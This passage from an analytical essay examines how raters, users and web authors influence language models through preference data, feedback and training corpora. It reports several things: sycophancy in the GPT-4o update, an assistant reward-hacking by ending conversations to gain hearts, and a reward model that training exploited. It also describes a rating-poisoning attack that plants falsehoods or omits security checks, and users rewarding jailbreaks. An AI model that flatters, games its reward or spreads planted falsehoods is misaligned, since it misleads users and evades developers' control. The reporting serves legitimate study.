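Here $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$ before training, $\pi^{*}(y)$ is the probability after it, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training favours high scores. Suppose the assistant used to give direct and careful answers equally often. The 60–40 split among raters makes the direct answer's score 0.4 higher. With $\beta$ at 1, the assistant gives the direct answer 60% of the time, matching the raters. This rises to 88% with $\beta$ at 5 and 98% with $\beta$ at 10, so the 40% of raters who prefer the careful answer almost never get it.

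Being in the minority on at least one preference is also common. If people split 60–40 on each of directness, formality and length, and the three preferences are unrelated, only about 22% are in the majority on all three.

Comparisons also don't record how much an answer matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information benefits the 20% who need it by 10 points each and annoys the other 80% by one point each. Including it would benefit users by 1.2 points on average. But the reward model is trained only on which answer each person prefers, and 80% prefer the one without the information, so it learns to leave the information out. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover average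 benefit from comparisons alone, though they warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Reward models don't copy the pooled raters faithfully. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared the opinions that reward models favoured on controversial topics with those of demographic groups. The models matched several groups poorly and sometimes rewarded harmful stereotypes. Prompting them to take a group's perspective didn't fix this. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models often gave more weight to superficial features of an answer than the people whose choices they were trained on. A slight preference among raters for a certain style could therefore produce an assistant that overuses it.

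Some preferences never reach the reward model because no candidate answer expresses them. Zhang and colleagues asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose between answers that reflected different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning. They also had 21 language models answer the same prompts. The models' English answers were almost all secular and focused on self-expression, and only 41% of people had preferences within the range the models covered. When a model wrote four candidate answers independently, only 15% of these sets of four included an answer with traditional values.

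Asking the model to write four answers representing diverse values raised that share to 60%. Zhang and colleagues then trained models to favour particular values, using another language model to choose the preferred answers. With ordinary candidate answers, the trained models beat the originals about half the time, roughly what chance would give. With the more varied candidates, they won about 70–90% of the time. Too little variety among the answers had been a bigger obstacle than too few raters with other views, and the developer controls how the candidates are produced.

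### Whether raters can gain by misreporting

A rater who cares about the outcome may do better by lying. In the colour example, the three people who like blue best could pretend to prefer green to red. If two of them did, red would fall to 5 wins, green would rise to 4 and blue would win with 6. If only one did, red and blue would tie.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that two newer methods for combining diverse preferences are also open to manipulation. With one of them, a single dishonest rater can in the worst case destroy almost all the benefit of training. A better voting rule would not remove the problem entirely. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, a classical result that An and Du review, any rule that picks a single winner when three or more options could win will give somebody a reason to lie in some situation, unless one person dictates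 the outcome.

These proofs concern incentives and do not show that paid raters act on them. To gain from lying, a rater must have views about how the assistant should behave, guess how others will vote and be given comparisons where a lie would help. The raters in the 2020 summarisation project earned an hourly wage and had little obvious stake in which summary won. Zhang and colleagues used attention tests and audited raters' written explanations. Such checks are better at catching carelessness than consistent, well-argued lies, so a coordinated group could be harder to stop.

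### Raters as executors of a specification

One could object that raters merely carry out the developer's wishes, since they work to instructions, unlike users who click a thumbs-up. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), researchers gave Scale AI written instructions and about 100 comparisons they had judged themselves. OpenAI wrote detailed instructions for each InstructGPT task and answered raters' questions in a shared chat room. It prioritised helpfulness when collecting training data, then told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

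The instructions given to raters can have a large effect on a reward model. Anthropic asked raters for the more helpful answer in one half of HH and the more harmless answer in the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model on each half and tested both on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 52.4% of cases, compared with 3.7% for the model trained on harmlessness. The two halves also contain different conversations, so the instructions may not explain the whole gap, but replacing some of the 115 raters seems unlikely to have had an effect this large.

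However, low agreement shows that the instructions didn't settle everything. In the 2019 project, even the researchers who wrote the instructions agreed with each other on only about 60% of choices between four answers. They agreed with the hired raters on 38% of choices in one task and 46% in another. As a group, the raters used their own judgement to decide whatever the instructions left open, although a typical member of a 40-person team supplied only about one comparison in 40. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) tested how the choice of raters, the rating scale, the treatment of disagreement and the training method affect a model. According to *Hidden Consensus* (2026), which summarises the results, each of these can change the model's behaviour. The developer decides all four, but may not know what the raters it hires will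 prefer.

Developers increasingly use language models as raters, sometimes with written principles to apply. In *TaP* (2025), people agreed with one another on nearly 80% of 300 samples, while models agreed with one another on more than 90%. People and models usually agreed on around 80%, and on 90% at best. A developer who wants its instructions applied uniformly therefore has good reason to replace human raters with models. But models can agree because they share a bias, and the 21 models that Zhang and colleagues tested shared a narrow range of values. Replacing human raters may then shift influence from them to whoever produced the models' training data.

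### Other rules and their costs

Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose replacing Borda count with maximal lotteries. A maximal lottery gives each answer a probability, chosen so that no other set of probabilities would beat it on average in majority comparisons. In the colour example it always picks blue. Sometimes majority preferences form a cycle, in which most people prefer red to blue, most prefer blue to green and most prefer green to red. If the majorities are equally large, the lottery picks each colour a third of the time, whereas a reward model would tend to settle on one by accident.

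Developers can approximate this with Nash learning, which trains an assistant to produce answers that people prefer to those of other versions of itself. Halpern and colleagues report that, if raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, no method using the same anonymous comparisons can guarantee a noticeably smaller worst-case loss of average satisfaction. The drawback is a strict form of majority rule. Given the 60–40 split on directness, a maximal lottery always picks the direct answer, so the minority does worse than under standard training with $\beta$ at 1.

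Another method, MaxMin-RLHF, trains the assistant for the people it would otherwise serve worst. This protects minorities, but it can give a small group with unusual demands a great deal of power. It is also one of the two methods proven to be open to manipulation.

Siththaranjan and colleagues keep the comparisons but have the reward model estimate a range of scores for each answer. A wide range indicates that something outside the data, such as the rater's identity or instructions, affects the choice. The developer can then score each answer near the bottom of its range, which penalises answers that some raters would strongly reject. When they trained on both halves of HH together, the best version of this approach cut the rate of preferring harmful answers from 25.1% to 13.4%, but accuracy in judging helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. Scoring answers this way also makes the assistant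 more cautious on any topic where people disagree, which users may not want.

Richer ratings could help with the Pell Grant problem. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) proved in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* that comparisons can lead to a much worse model than necessary, even when they are unlimited, error-free and based on a single standard of quality. They recommend having people score answers on a meaningful scale instead. This takes more care and probably more money, and the inconsistent scores in PRISM suggest that people find such a scale hard to use reliably.

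*Hidden Consensus* argues that even methods designed for diverse raters lose acceptable alternatives if they end up with a single target. A developer can avoid this by training several reward models for different groups or by adapting one to each user, as *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* recommends. The person who wants caveats would then get them regardless of what the other 60% prefer. Halpern and colleagues note that most users supply too few ratings to train a model of their own, so these methods describe each person as a mixture of a few common types. They also warn that personalisation can narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe. The developer would then have to decide how far an assistant should follow a user's preferences, which the ratings again do not determine.

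## Users whose ratings and conversations retrain the system

When a developer trains an assistant on users' ratings and conversations, one person's reactions can change it for everyone, whereas personalisation changes it only for that person. Unlike paid raters, users have no instructions to follow. They probably rate an answer because it pleased or annoyed them, without considering how the rating might affect the next model.

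Microsoft's Tay, a chatbot released on Twitter in March 2016, is weak evidence of what happens when users retrain a model, though people often cite it as an early warning. At its launch, Fortune (2016) reported that Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it. It was soon posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft withdrew it and apologised in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016). However, The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2016) reported that users could make Tay repost any message by first telling it "repeat after me", which a program can do without learning anything from the message. It is unclear how many of the offensive posts were produced this way.

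### From one user's chat to the next version

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta retrained the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta released eight new versions of the underlying model between August 2024 and April 2025. Millions of conversations with each version supplied training material for the next.

Meta first discards conversations that fail safety checks or could identify someone. A program then groups similar messages and removes near-duplicates. Meta also limits each character to 3% of the conversations and ensures that at least 10% are opening exchanges. Paid annotators read some of the remaining conversations, rank alternative replies and rewrite bad ones, and Meta fits a reward model to their rankings.

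To make new training examples, a model writes several replies to a real user's message, and the reward model scores them based on what it learned from annotators' preferences. The best reply becomes a training example if its score is high enough. At this stage, users mostly influence which messages the next version is trained on, and have less influence over the replies it learns to give.

Users' reactions play a smaller part. Meta trained models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, add a heart, give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or write a comment. In the end it used only the predictions of continuing and of a thumbs-up, which were the most reliable, and it used them only to help choose training examples. Nie and colleagues found that users' reactions remained noisy even after extensive filtering.

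People who never rate anything can still affect which version Meta keeps. In a week-long A/B test, Meta gives a new version to some randomly chosen users and the old version to others, then compares how regularly people in the two groups chat and how much they use the characters. Seven of the eight new versions improved both measures, by up to 8.8% and 19.4% respectively.

An assistant with memory stores facts about a user and adds them to the model's input in that person's later conversations. This can change the answers that person gets, sometimes considerably, but unlike retraining, it doesn't change the model's weights, so it doesn't affect other users. Custom instructions, which a user writes to adjust an assistant's manner, also apply only to that user.

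User feedback isn't labelled as personal or general. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. If a developer trained on that correction, the assistant might start giving vegan recipes to everyone who asks for pasta. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a language model decide which feedback in real conversations should apply to all users. It accepted 47.9% of the feedback, and a human checker agreed with 86% of the decisions in a sample. Whoever writes the instructions for this filter therefore decides which feedback can change the shared model.

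### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI also uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users to help teach its models to apply its written principles, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on an update that went wrong. On 24 April 2025 the company began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

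OpenAI trains its models with several weighted rewards, for example for correct, helpful and safe answers. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI came to believe that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

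For example, suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer one point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer three points above the candid one. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the candid answer leads by 0.6 points (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3). If the users' ratings stay the same but the weights change to 0.7 and 0.3, it trails by 0.2 points. If the model gave both answers equally often before training, and $\beta$ in the earlier formula is 5, the trained model gives the flattering answer 5% of the time with the first weights and 73% with the second.

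OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and gives neither the actual weights nor the result of training without the thumbs signal, so it is unclear how much of the change came from users' ratings. Some of the behaviour may also have started earlier. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a republished New York Times article, reports that in March OpenAI's leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

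OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update looked good, but none of those required for a launch measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users had responded well.

Users' approval thus served both as a reward during training and as evidence that the training had worked, so the A/B test was unlikely to expose flattery that users enjoyed. The lender's test on held-back decisions has the same weakness.

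Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some were more concerned about tone and style. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the team responsible for the model's behaviour found the update too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. In both accounts, the company gave more weight to users' reactions than to its own testers' judgement.

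OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night it quickly reduced the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could have reversed the update at any time that weekend, but until Sunday it didn't know it needed to, which is the kind of lost control Wiener described.

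The new behaviour went against the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, which discourages sycophancy. Users' ratings probably helped move the model away from this written rule. But there is no sign that anyone was trying to make ChatGPT flatter strangers, and users could not have undone the change themselves. OpenAI had chosen to collect the ratings, set their weight and trusted the A/B test, and it accepted responsibility for interpreting the feedback correctly. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

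### Raising the weight on users' reactions

A Meta experiment made the comparison missing from OpenAI's account. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of an assistant that differed only in the weight given to predicted heart reactions. They set this weight to 0, 0.1 or 0.3 and kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3.

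Users put a heart on about 0.1% of the assistant's messages. Meta raised that share to 10% in a training set of a million examples, and trained a model on the set to predict which messages would get a heart. Any message without a heart counted as a negative example, so a satisfied user who didn't tap the heart had the same effect on the model as one who disliked the answer.

Each version then answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users:

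| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million messages. To get them, Meta would have had to accept an assistant that scored considerably lower on its own helpfulness model.

The goodbyes arose because users often add a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, which made messages containing "bye" twice as likely as average to receive one. The version with the highest weight learned to end conversations unnecessarily, and sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to someone whose messages it couldn't understand. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version without them. Users who tapped the heart had liked how a conversation ended,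 but that didn't mean they wanted the next one to end sooner.

Users sent hearts most often in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, but the model trained on them also served people who wanted something else. People who like to send hearts have extra influence over everyone's assistant. Paid raters present a similar problem, because a standard reward model merges their differing preferences into a Borda count.

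The heart predictor also scored some justified refusals low, because users rarely react warmly to being refused. Removing some of the affected examples made little difference, so Meta kept them and relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. Safety scores still fell somewhat in both versions trained on hearts.

Meta could estimate a new version's popularity before releasing it, because across ten earlier versions of the assistant the average predicted score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts users gave. But Meta could not have learned from the predictor that the assistant became less helpful as it gained hearts. Han and colleagues found the goodbyes by reading examples, and they remark that changes are harder to interpret when users, rather than researchers, define the reward. They considered the weight of 0.1 a healthy balance.

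The twelfth version of Meta's character models had a similar problem. On users' messages, the reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, an unusually high win rate, but on internal test conversations it did so in only 43.7%. When real users tried the new version, their use of the characters fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model, and Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning.

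### Ratings from hostile users

The users in these cases were not trying to change the model. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested what a user could do on purpose with only the ordinary tools of writing prompts and rating answers.

The attacker cannot write the answers that will become training examples, so they have to get the model to produce them. Hillel and colleagues worded requests so that the model would give a false answer roughly half the time, then upvoted the false answers and downvoted the true ones. If the model never gave the false answer, there would be nothing to upvote, and if it always did, training would have little left to strengthen. GPT-5, a far more capable model than those in the training experiments, gave the false answer 43% of the time when prompted this way, though the researchers did not retrain it.

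The main experiments used Zephyr-7B-beta, an openly available model with 7 billion parameters. The training set had 2,000 examples, of which 10% were hostile and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary feedback. One aim was to make the model treat an animal the researchers had invented as real. Before training, it chose the false description in 5% of two-choice questions. After training on the simulated user's ratings, it did so in 51% or 65%, depending on how the attacker worded the requests.

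To estimate an upper bound on the attack's effect, the researchers let the attacker write false answers directly into the training data and label them as good. The model then chose the falsehood on 97% of two-choice questions and stated it in 93% of its answers to open-ended questions. It scored nearly the same on a short test of general knowledge and reasoning before and after this training (63.2% and 62.9%). Scores also stayed steady, at around 60%, in the attack that used only ratings. A developer who checked only general ability would probably miss the change.

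The smallest successful attack used 100 hostile ratings to plant false financial news. When the researchers mixed these with 10,000 ordinary ratings, so that about 1% were hostile, the model still chose the false headline in 73% of two-choice questions, up from 34% without the attack. Success depended mainly on the number of hostile ratings, and adding ordinary ones did little to reduce their effect. Hillel and colleagues suggest this is because the ordinary ratings concerned other topics, and cite a similar result for poisoned training data. Records for other profiles also made no difference in the lender example.

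One person could easily submit a hundred ratings, but the experiment made the attack easier than it would be in practice. The researchers put all the hostile ratings directly into the training set. A process like Meta's would remove many of them as near-duplicates, and its annotators might catch others. Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they could not test. A large provider may also have far more than 10,000 ordinary ratings, some of them on the same subject, so the experiment doesn't establish that 100 hostile ratings would be enough to affect its system.

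The attack also worked much less well on open questions, which are closer to what people ask an assistant. With up to 5,000 training examples, up to 40% of them hostile, the model still reverted to its original answers about the invented animal and the financial news. When 5,000 of 10,000 ratings were hostile, only 16% of answers contained the false content. A different training method, direct preference optimisation, gave about 11% on two-choice questions and 5% on open ones. Hillel and colleagues call these effects comparable to the main results, but they look much weaker.

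Computer code was the exception. With 200 hostile ratings out of 2,000, the model left out a standard security check in 60% of its answers to open programming requests. It could already write the code with or without the check, so the ratings only had to make leaving it out more common. Getting the model to treat a nonexistent animal as real, by contrast, meant overcoming what it had learned in pretraining. An attacker may therefore find it easier to bring out a bad habit that a model already has than to teach it a new falsehood.

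Someone who attacks the system this way comes closer to controlling its behaviour than the people who tapped hearts, because they choose the outcome they are aiming for. But they cannot see which of their ratings are kept after filtering, and they have to wait for the next version to find out whether the attack worked.

### Why developers still want users' feedback

Developers could avoid these risks by having other models judge the answers instead of users, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that this would lose information that models cannot supply for themselves. In one of their examples, an answer gives a command to delete inactive accounts from a database but leaves out the word "inactive", so running it would delete every account. A user who ran the command would discover the mistake from the result.

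One experiment started with good answers to 500 difficult questions, mostly about programming, mathematics and logic. A model inserted an error into each answer in four different ways, and other models then tried to improve the flawed answers, with or without feedback. A large model fixed 95.6% of the errors with feedback and 86.3% without it, while a small model fixed 77.9% and 42.7%. The model that inserted the errors also wrote the feedback, so the feedback drew on more information about what was wrong than most users would have.

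Comments from real conversations also helped, raising the share of problems resolved from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one. These figures are less certain because they rely on another model's assessments of whether the new answer dealt with the complaint. Human checkers agreed with those assessments only a little more often than expected by chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

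The experiment also showed that a model judge can miss improvements made in response to user feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues selected the real conversations in which only the answer written with feedback had resolved the user's problem, and asked a strong model which of the two answers was better. It chose the answer written with feedback in 34% of cases when the large model had written both, and in 54% when the small one had. A developer that replaces people with model judges may therefore discard improvements that only users could have prompted.

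There is also evidence that users' reactions make poor training data. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied two public collections of conversations with chatbots. In the later parts of long conversations, more than half of users' messages contained feedback, mostly complaints and requests to try again. Praise was rare, and the prompts that led to it were slightly more toxic than average. Reading examples, Liu and colleagues found users praising the model for answering requests it should have refused, and some encouraging it to go further. A developer who simply rewarded praised answers would therefore be rewarding successful jailbreaks.

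Training on praise and complaints had mixed results. One small model's score on long, complex questions fell from 26.0 to between 21.3 and 24.3, depending on the collection, but another small model's scores rose or barely changed. Liu and colleagues also had a stronger model rewrite each criticised answer in light of the complaint, then trained the small models on the rewritten answers. In most cases this worked better on short questions than training on fresh answers written without the complaint, but it worked worse on complex ones, possibly because a model trained to guess what dissatisfied users meant follows detailed instructions less closely. GPT-4 marked both tests, so the weakness that Don-Yehiya and colleagues found in model judges could also explain part of the loss.

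These findings are easier to reconcile if a developer treats comments and thumbs-ups as different kinds of evidence. If a user comments that a command deletes every account, an engineer can confirm the error before changing anything. A thumbs-up records only that the user was pleased, possibly because the system flattered them or because a jailbreak worked.

Users can also be pleased with a failed task because they don't know it failed. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) simulated small assistants that retrained each night on the tasks their user seemed happy with. Each assistant served one user, so its mistakes affected nobody else, but they could build up from one night to the next. In shopping tasks lasting two weeks, assistants that trained on a larger share of failures generally performed worse by the end (a correlation of −0.81 across 97 runs).

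In a customer-service test, simulated customers could see the conversation but not the company's database, so they could not tell whether the assistant had done what they asked. Many thanked it anyway. A program interpreted the customers' reactions correctly, but 80% of the examples the assistant learned from were failed tasks. A developer with access to the database could have checked whether each task had succeeded before training the assistant on the customer's thanks.

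## Authors, publishers and states whose text fills the training corpus

Unlike users, people who write web pages don't see the answers of the models trained on those pages, and many wrote them before chat assistants existed. A single author usually has no noticeable influence on a model that learns from billions of pages. A government or large publisher can have much more influence, because it can get the same wording onto millions of pages.

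### From web page to training example

Many language models learn from Common Crawl, a free archive that by February 2024 held text from more than 250 billion web pages collected over 17 years. According to *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the foundation behind the archive keeps a huge database of web addresses, gathered from a defunct search engine, site maps and known domains. Each month it draws a roughly random sample of these addresses and downloads the pages, without following links. A website with many addresses in the database therefore tends to supply many pages, even if hardly anyone reads them.

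Raw web pages include advertisements, menus and gibberish, so whoever prepares a corpus filters the pages and removes duplicates. The developer then mixes the web text with other material, such as books and computer code, and decides how much of each language to include. Meta trained Llama 2 on very little Chinese text, for example, so people writing in Chinese had little influence on it.

Deduplication leaves many copies in place. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) examines FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two open corpora built from Common Crawl. Both were deduplicated within each crawl but not between crawls, so an article that stays online can enter several times. Li and colleagues extracted 118 million state media articles, but only 58 million would remain after deduplication across all the crawls. Partial copies can also survive. If two websites paste the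 same three paragraphs into otherwise different pages, neither page is a duplicate of the other, and the model learns from the paragraphs twice.

Authors also gain influence when others withdraw their text. State media are news outlets that a government owns, runs or heavily influences. They are usually free to read, and they include both editorially independent outlets, such as the BBC, and state-controlled ones, such as Russia's RT. Li and colleagues found that state-controlled outlets supplied 39% of the English state-media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Their share jumped in 2016, when the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled, and again in late 2024, when pages from independent outlets fell several-fold as publishers opted out of web crawling.

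State media made up only 0.36% of English pages in 2013 and 0.19% in 2025. Over that period, controlled outlets rose only from about 0.14% to 0.18% of all English pages, while independent state outlets fell from about 0.22% to 0.01%. The exact figures depend on which outlets count as controlled. Li and colleagues applied 2025 ratings to every year, and those ratings reclassified the US agency that runs Voice of America as controlled. With 2022 ratings, controlled outlets' share of state media pages rises from 33% to 82%. A publisher that blocks crawlers keeps its articles out of training but also gives up its influence over what models learn.

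### Scripted news in a Chinese corpus

Waight and colleagues investigated whether government control of a country's media also affects language models. *Nature* published their six studies, five of them about China, in May 2026.

The first study measured how much state-coordinated text a typical corpus contains. The researchers collected about 530,000 newspaper articles that earlier work had traced to central government scripts, and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping. They then searched for the same wording in the 189 million Chinese documents of CulturaX, an open corpus derived from Common Crawl.

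Two documents counted as a match if the cosine similarity of their five-word sequences was at least 0.2. For example, two documents that each contain 100 different sequences and share 20 of them have a similarity of 0.2. Two research assistants checked pairs just above this threshold and judged that 86% and 95% of them involved copying, either from each other or from a common source.

In total, 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of the corpus, matched state-coordinated text. This is about 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. The comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because it counts state-coordinated wording copied anywhere on the web but only Wikipedia's own pages. When Waight and colleagues searched for Wikipedia text in the same way, the ratio was 12 to 1.

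What a model learns about a subject depends heavily on the documents that discuss it. Between 3.28% and 23.98% of the documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions matched, depending on the leader or institution. Documents about football and the weather matched at about the average rate.

Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites. Most of the other documents had apparently picked up the wording second-hand, and they typically shared passages with the official articles rather than whole articles. A developer that excluded every official site would therefore still train on most of this text.

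CulturaX is public, but developers of commercial models don't disclose their training data. In the second study, Waight and colleagues therefore tested whether such models had memorised official wording. They selected the 1,000 phrases of 20 words that best distinguished state-coordinated articles from other Chinese web text, gave each model the first ten words of each phrase, and compared its continuation with the original. They counted a continuation as memorised if fewer than about 40% of its characters would have to change to match the original.

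The five models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, had memorised between 3% and almost 10% of the official phrases. These rates were at least as high as for phrases typical of other Chinese web pages. This is good evidence that the models' training data included the official wording, but not that it affected their answers about politics.

### Adding scripted articles to a model

The third study is the only one of the six that changed a model's training data, so it provides the direct causal evidence. Waight and colleagues continued pretraining the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. They trained one version on scripted news, a second on unscripted articles from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length, and a third on ordinary documents from CulturaX. They then gave all the versions, including an unaltered base model, the same post-training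 in English.

The researchers asked the models 144 questions about China in Chinese and had GPT-4o judge which answers were more favourable to the Chinese government. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the altered model gave a more favourable answer than the base model almost 80% of the time. Training on unscripted news or ordinary web text also made answers more favourable, but by less. The official scripts therefore had an effect beyond that of more Chinese text or more news about the same events.

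When asked whether China is an autocracy, the base model and the version trained on 64,000 ordinary documents both answered yes. The version trained on scripted news answered that China is a democratic country. Such differences can be large, but the 80% figure measures only how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much.

The experiment probably exaggerates the effect of 6,400 articles on a commercial model. Llama 2 had been trained on little Chinese text, so there was less earlier material to outweigh the new articles. The scripted news also came at the end of pretraining, and later examples tend to affect a model more than earlier ones. Waight and colleagues present the result as a plausible mechanism and say they do not know how closely the experiment resembles commercial training.

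The effect was strongest when the researchers asked in Chinese. It also appeared in Japanese and, less strongly, in Korean, whose writing shares some tokens (the units into which a model divides text) with Chinese. There was some effect in English too.

A government can affect a model's answers in its own language even if its text is a tiny part of the whole corpus. Suppose a corpus has 10,000 English pages about China's political system, 5% of which use the official description, and 1,000 Chinese pages, 24% of which do. Fewer than 7% of all these pages use it. But a model learns to predict what comes next in a text, and the Chinese pages are the best guide when that text is in Chinese. The model will therefore give the official description a probability closer to 24% when it is writing in Chinese.

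### The same question in two languages

If commercial models learned from state-coordinated text in this way, they should give more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, Waight and colleagues tested this by putting political questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages. They translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing the original language of each. For questions about China, the assistants judged the answer originally written in Chinese more favourable 75.3% of the time. For other questions the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

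With language models as judges, the figures for questions about China were 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for the larger GPT-4o, 68.8% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. Several models also treated Russia and North Korea more favourably in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States.

The researchers controlled the language of each question, so the study shows that asking in Chinese causes more favourable answers. Attributing this effect to state media is an inference. People who write in Chinese may view China more favourably for other reasons, and post-training may work differently in the two languages. A more favourable answer could also still be critical.

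The fifth study repeated the comparison with questions people had actually asked, including 822 from a collection of ChatGPT conversations, and found the same pattern. Half of the political requests sampled from that collection were for help writing text such as school essays. Some of the model's wording may therefore reach people who never used the model, and could later end up on the web and be used as training data.

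In the sixth study, Waight and colleagues looked for the pattern outside China. They chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language, because one government's media rules are likely to affect much of the text in that language. They put about 134 questions per country to four models, in English and in the national language. Where the press was less free, according to the World Press Freedom Index, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable to those in power than answers in English. In the freest countries, answers in the two languages were similar, or those in the national language were slightly more critical.

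This is a correlation, and countries with a controlled press also differ from others in wealth, politics and the amount of text they put online. Two checks make some other explanations less likely. The pattern did not appear when the researchers asked about China or the United States in the same languages, so these languages don't produce more flattering answers about everything. The pattern also largely held when they compared against Spanish or Chinese instead of English.

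Waight and colleagues concede that no single study is decisive, but argue that state media control best explains the results of all six. Their argument best supports the claim that official text enters training data and can change a model's answers. It is weaker on how much state media contributes to the differences between commercial models' answers in different languages. Measuring that would require retraining a commercial model without the official text, which even the developer would find hard to remove because so much of it has been copied onto other sites.

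### The replication on newer models

The commercial models in the article were old by the time it appeared, so the researchers repeated the main tests on newer ones. Messing, one of the researchers, reports in an account of this work that every newer model still gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, including China, there was a very strong negative correlation (−0.89) between press freedom and favourable answers in the national language.

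Among other changes to the method, the researchers excluded questions that a model refused to answer. According to *Cross-National Audit*, a page on the project's website, this removed 2.5% of the questions for GPT-5.5 but 33.6% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. If a model refuses the most sensitive questions, its remaining answers may not be typical.

Messing also reports that newer models have memorised much more of the official wording. The increase is harder to interpret, because the researchers told the newer models to continue the text without commentary and let them write up to four times as much. *Memorization Evidence* explains that the researchers also began looking for the expected words anywhere in the continuation, which can only add matches. They rescored the older models' answers the same way, but those answers were shorter and so had fewer places for a match.

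DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, had one of the smaller gaps between languages. Judges chose its Chinese answers about China as more favourable only 59% of the time, because its English answers were already strongly favourable. *Model Audit* puts its odds of giving the more favourable answer at about 40 times those of the average model. Publicly available web text is unlikely to explain this on its own, since American developers can train on the same pages. DeepSeek's own choices, or the Chinese regulations it works under, probably affected its answers more than official wording on the open web affected those of its competitors.

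### Languages with few other sources

Chinese has a great deal of other text online to compete with official wording. Many smaller languages don't. Li and colleagues released their 118 million articles as a data set called WorldStateMedia, which covers 136 countries and 114 languages. They used it to estimate how much of each language's text in FineWeb-2 comes from state media:

| Language | State media as a share of all pages | Share of those state-media pages from controlled outlets |
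|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Scottish Gaelic | 6.4% | 0% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |

In Nynorsk and Scottish Gaelic, the pages come from editorially independent public broadcasters, so a high share doesn't by itself indicate propaganda. The broadcasters' journalists have an unusually large influence on how models write in those languages.

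The figures for Russian and Chinese are only 1.0% and 0.2%. The Chinese figure is much lower than the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found, but the two are compatible because they counted official wording wherever it appeared, while Li and colleagues counted pages on the outlets' own websites. The table may therefore understate how far state media's wording has spread in other languages.

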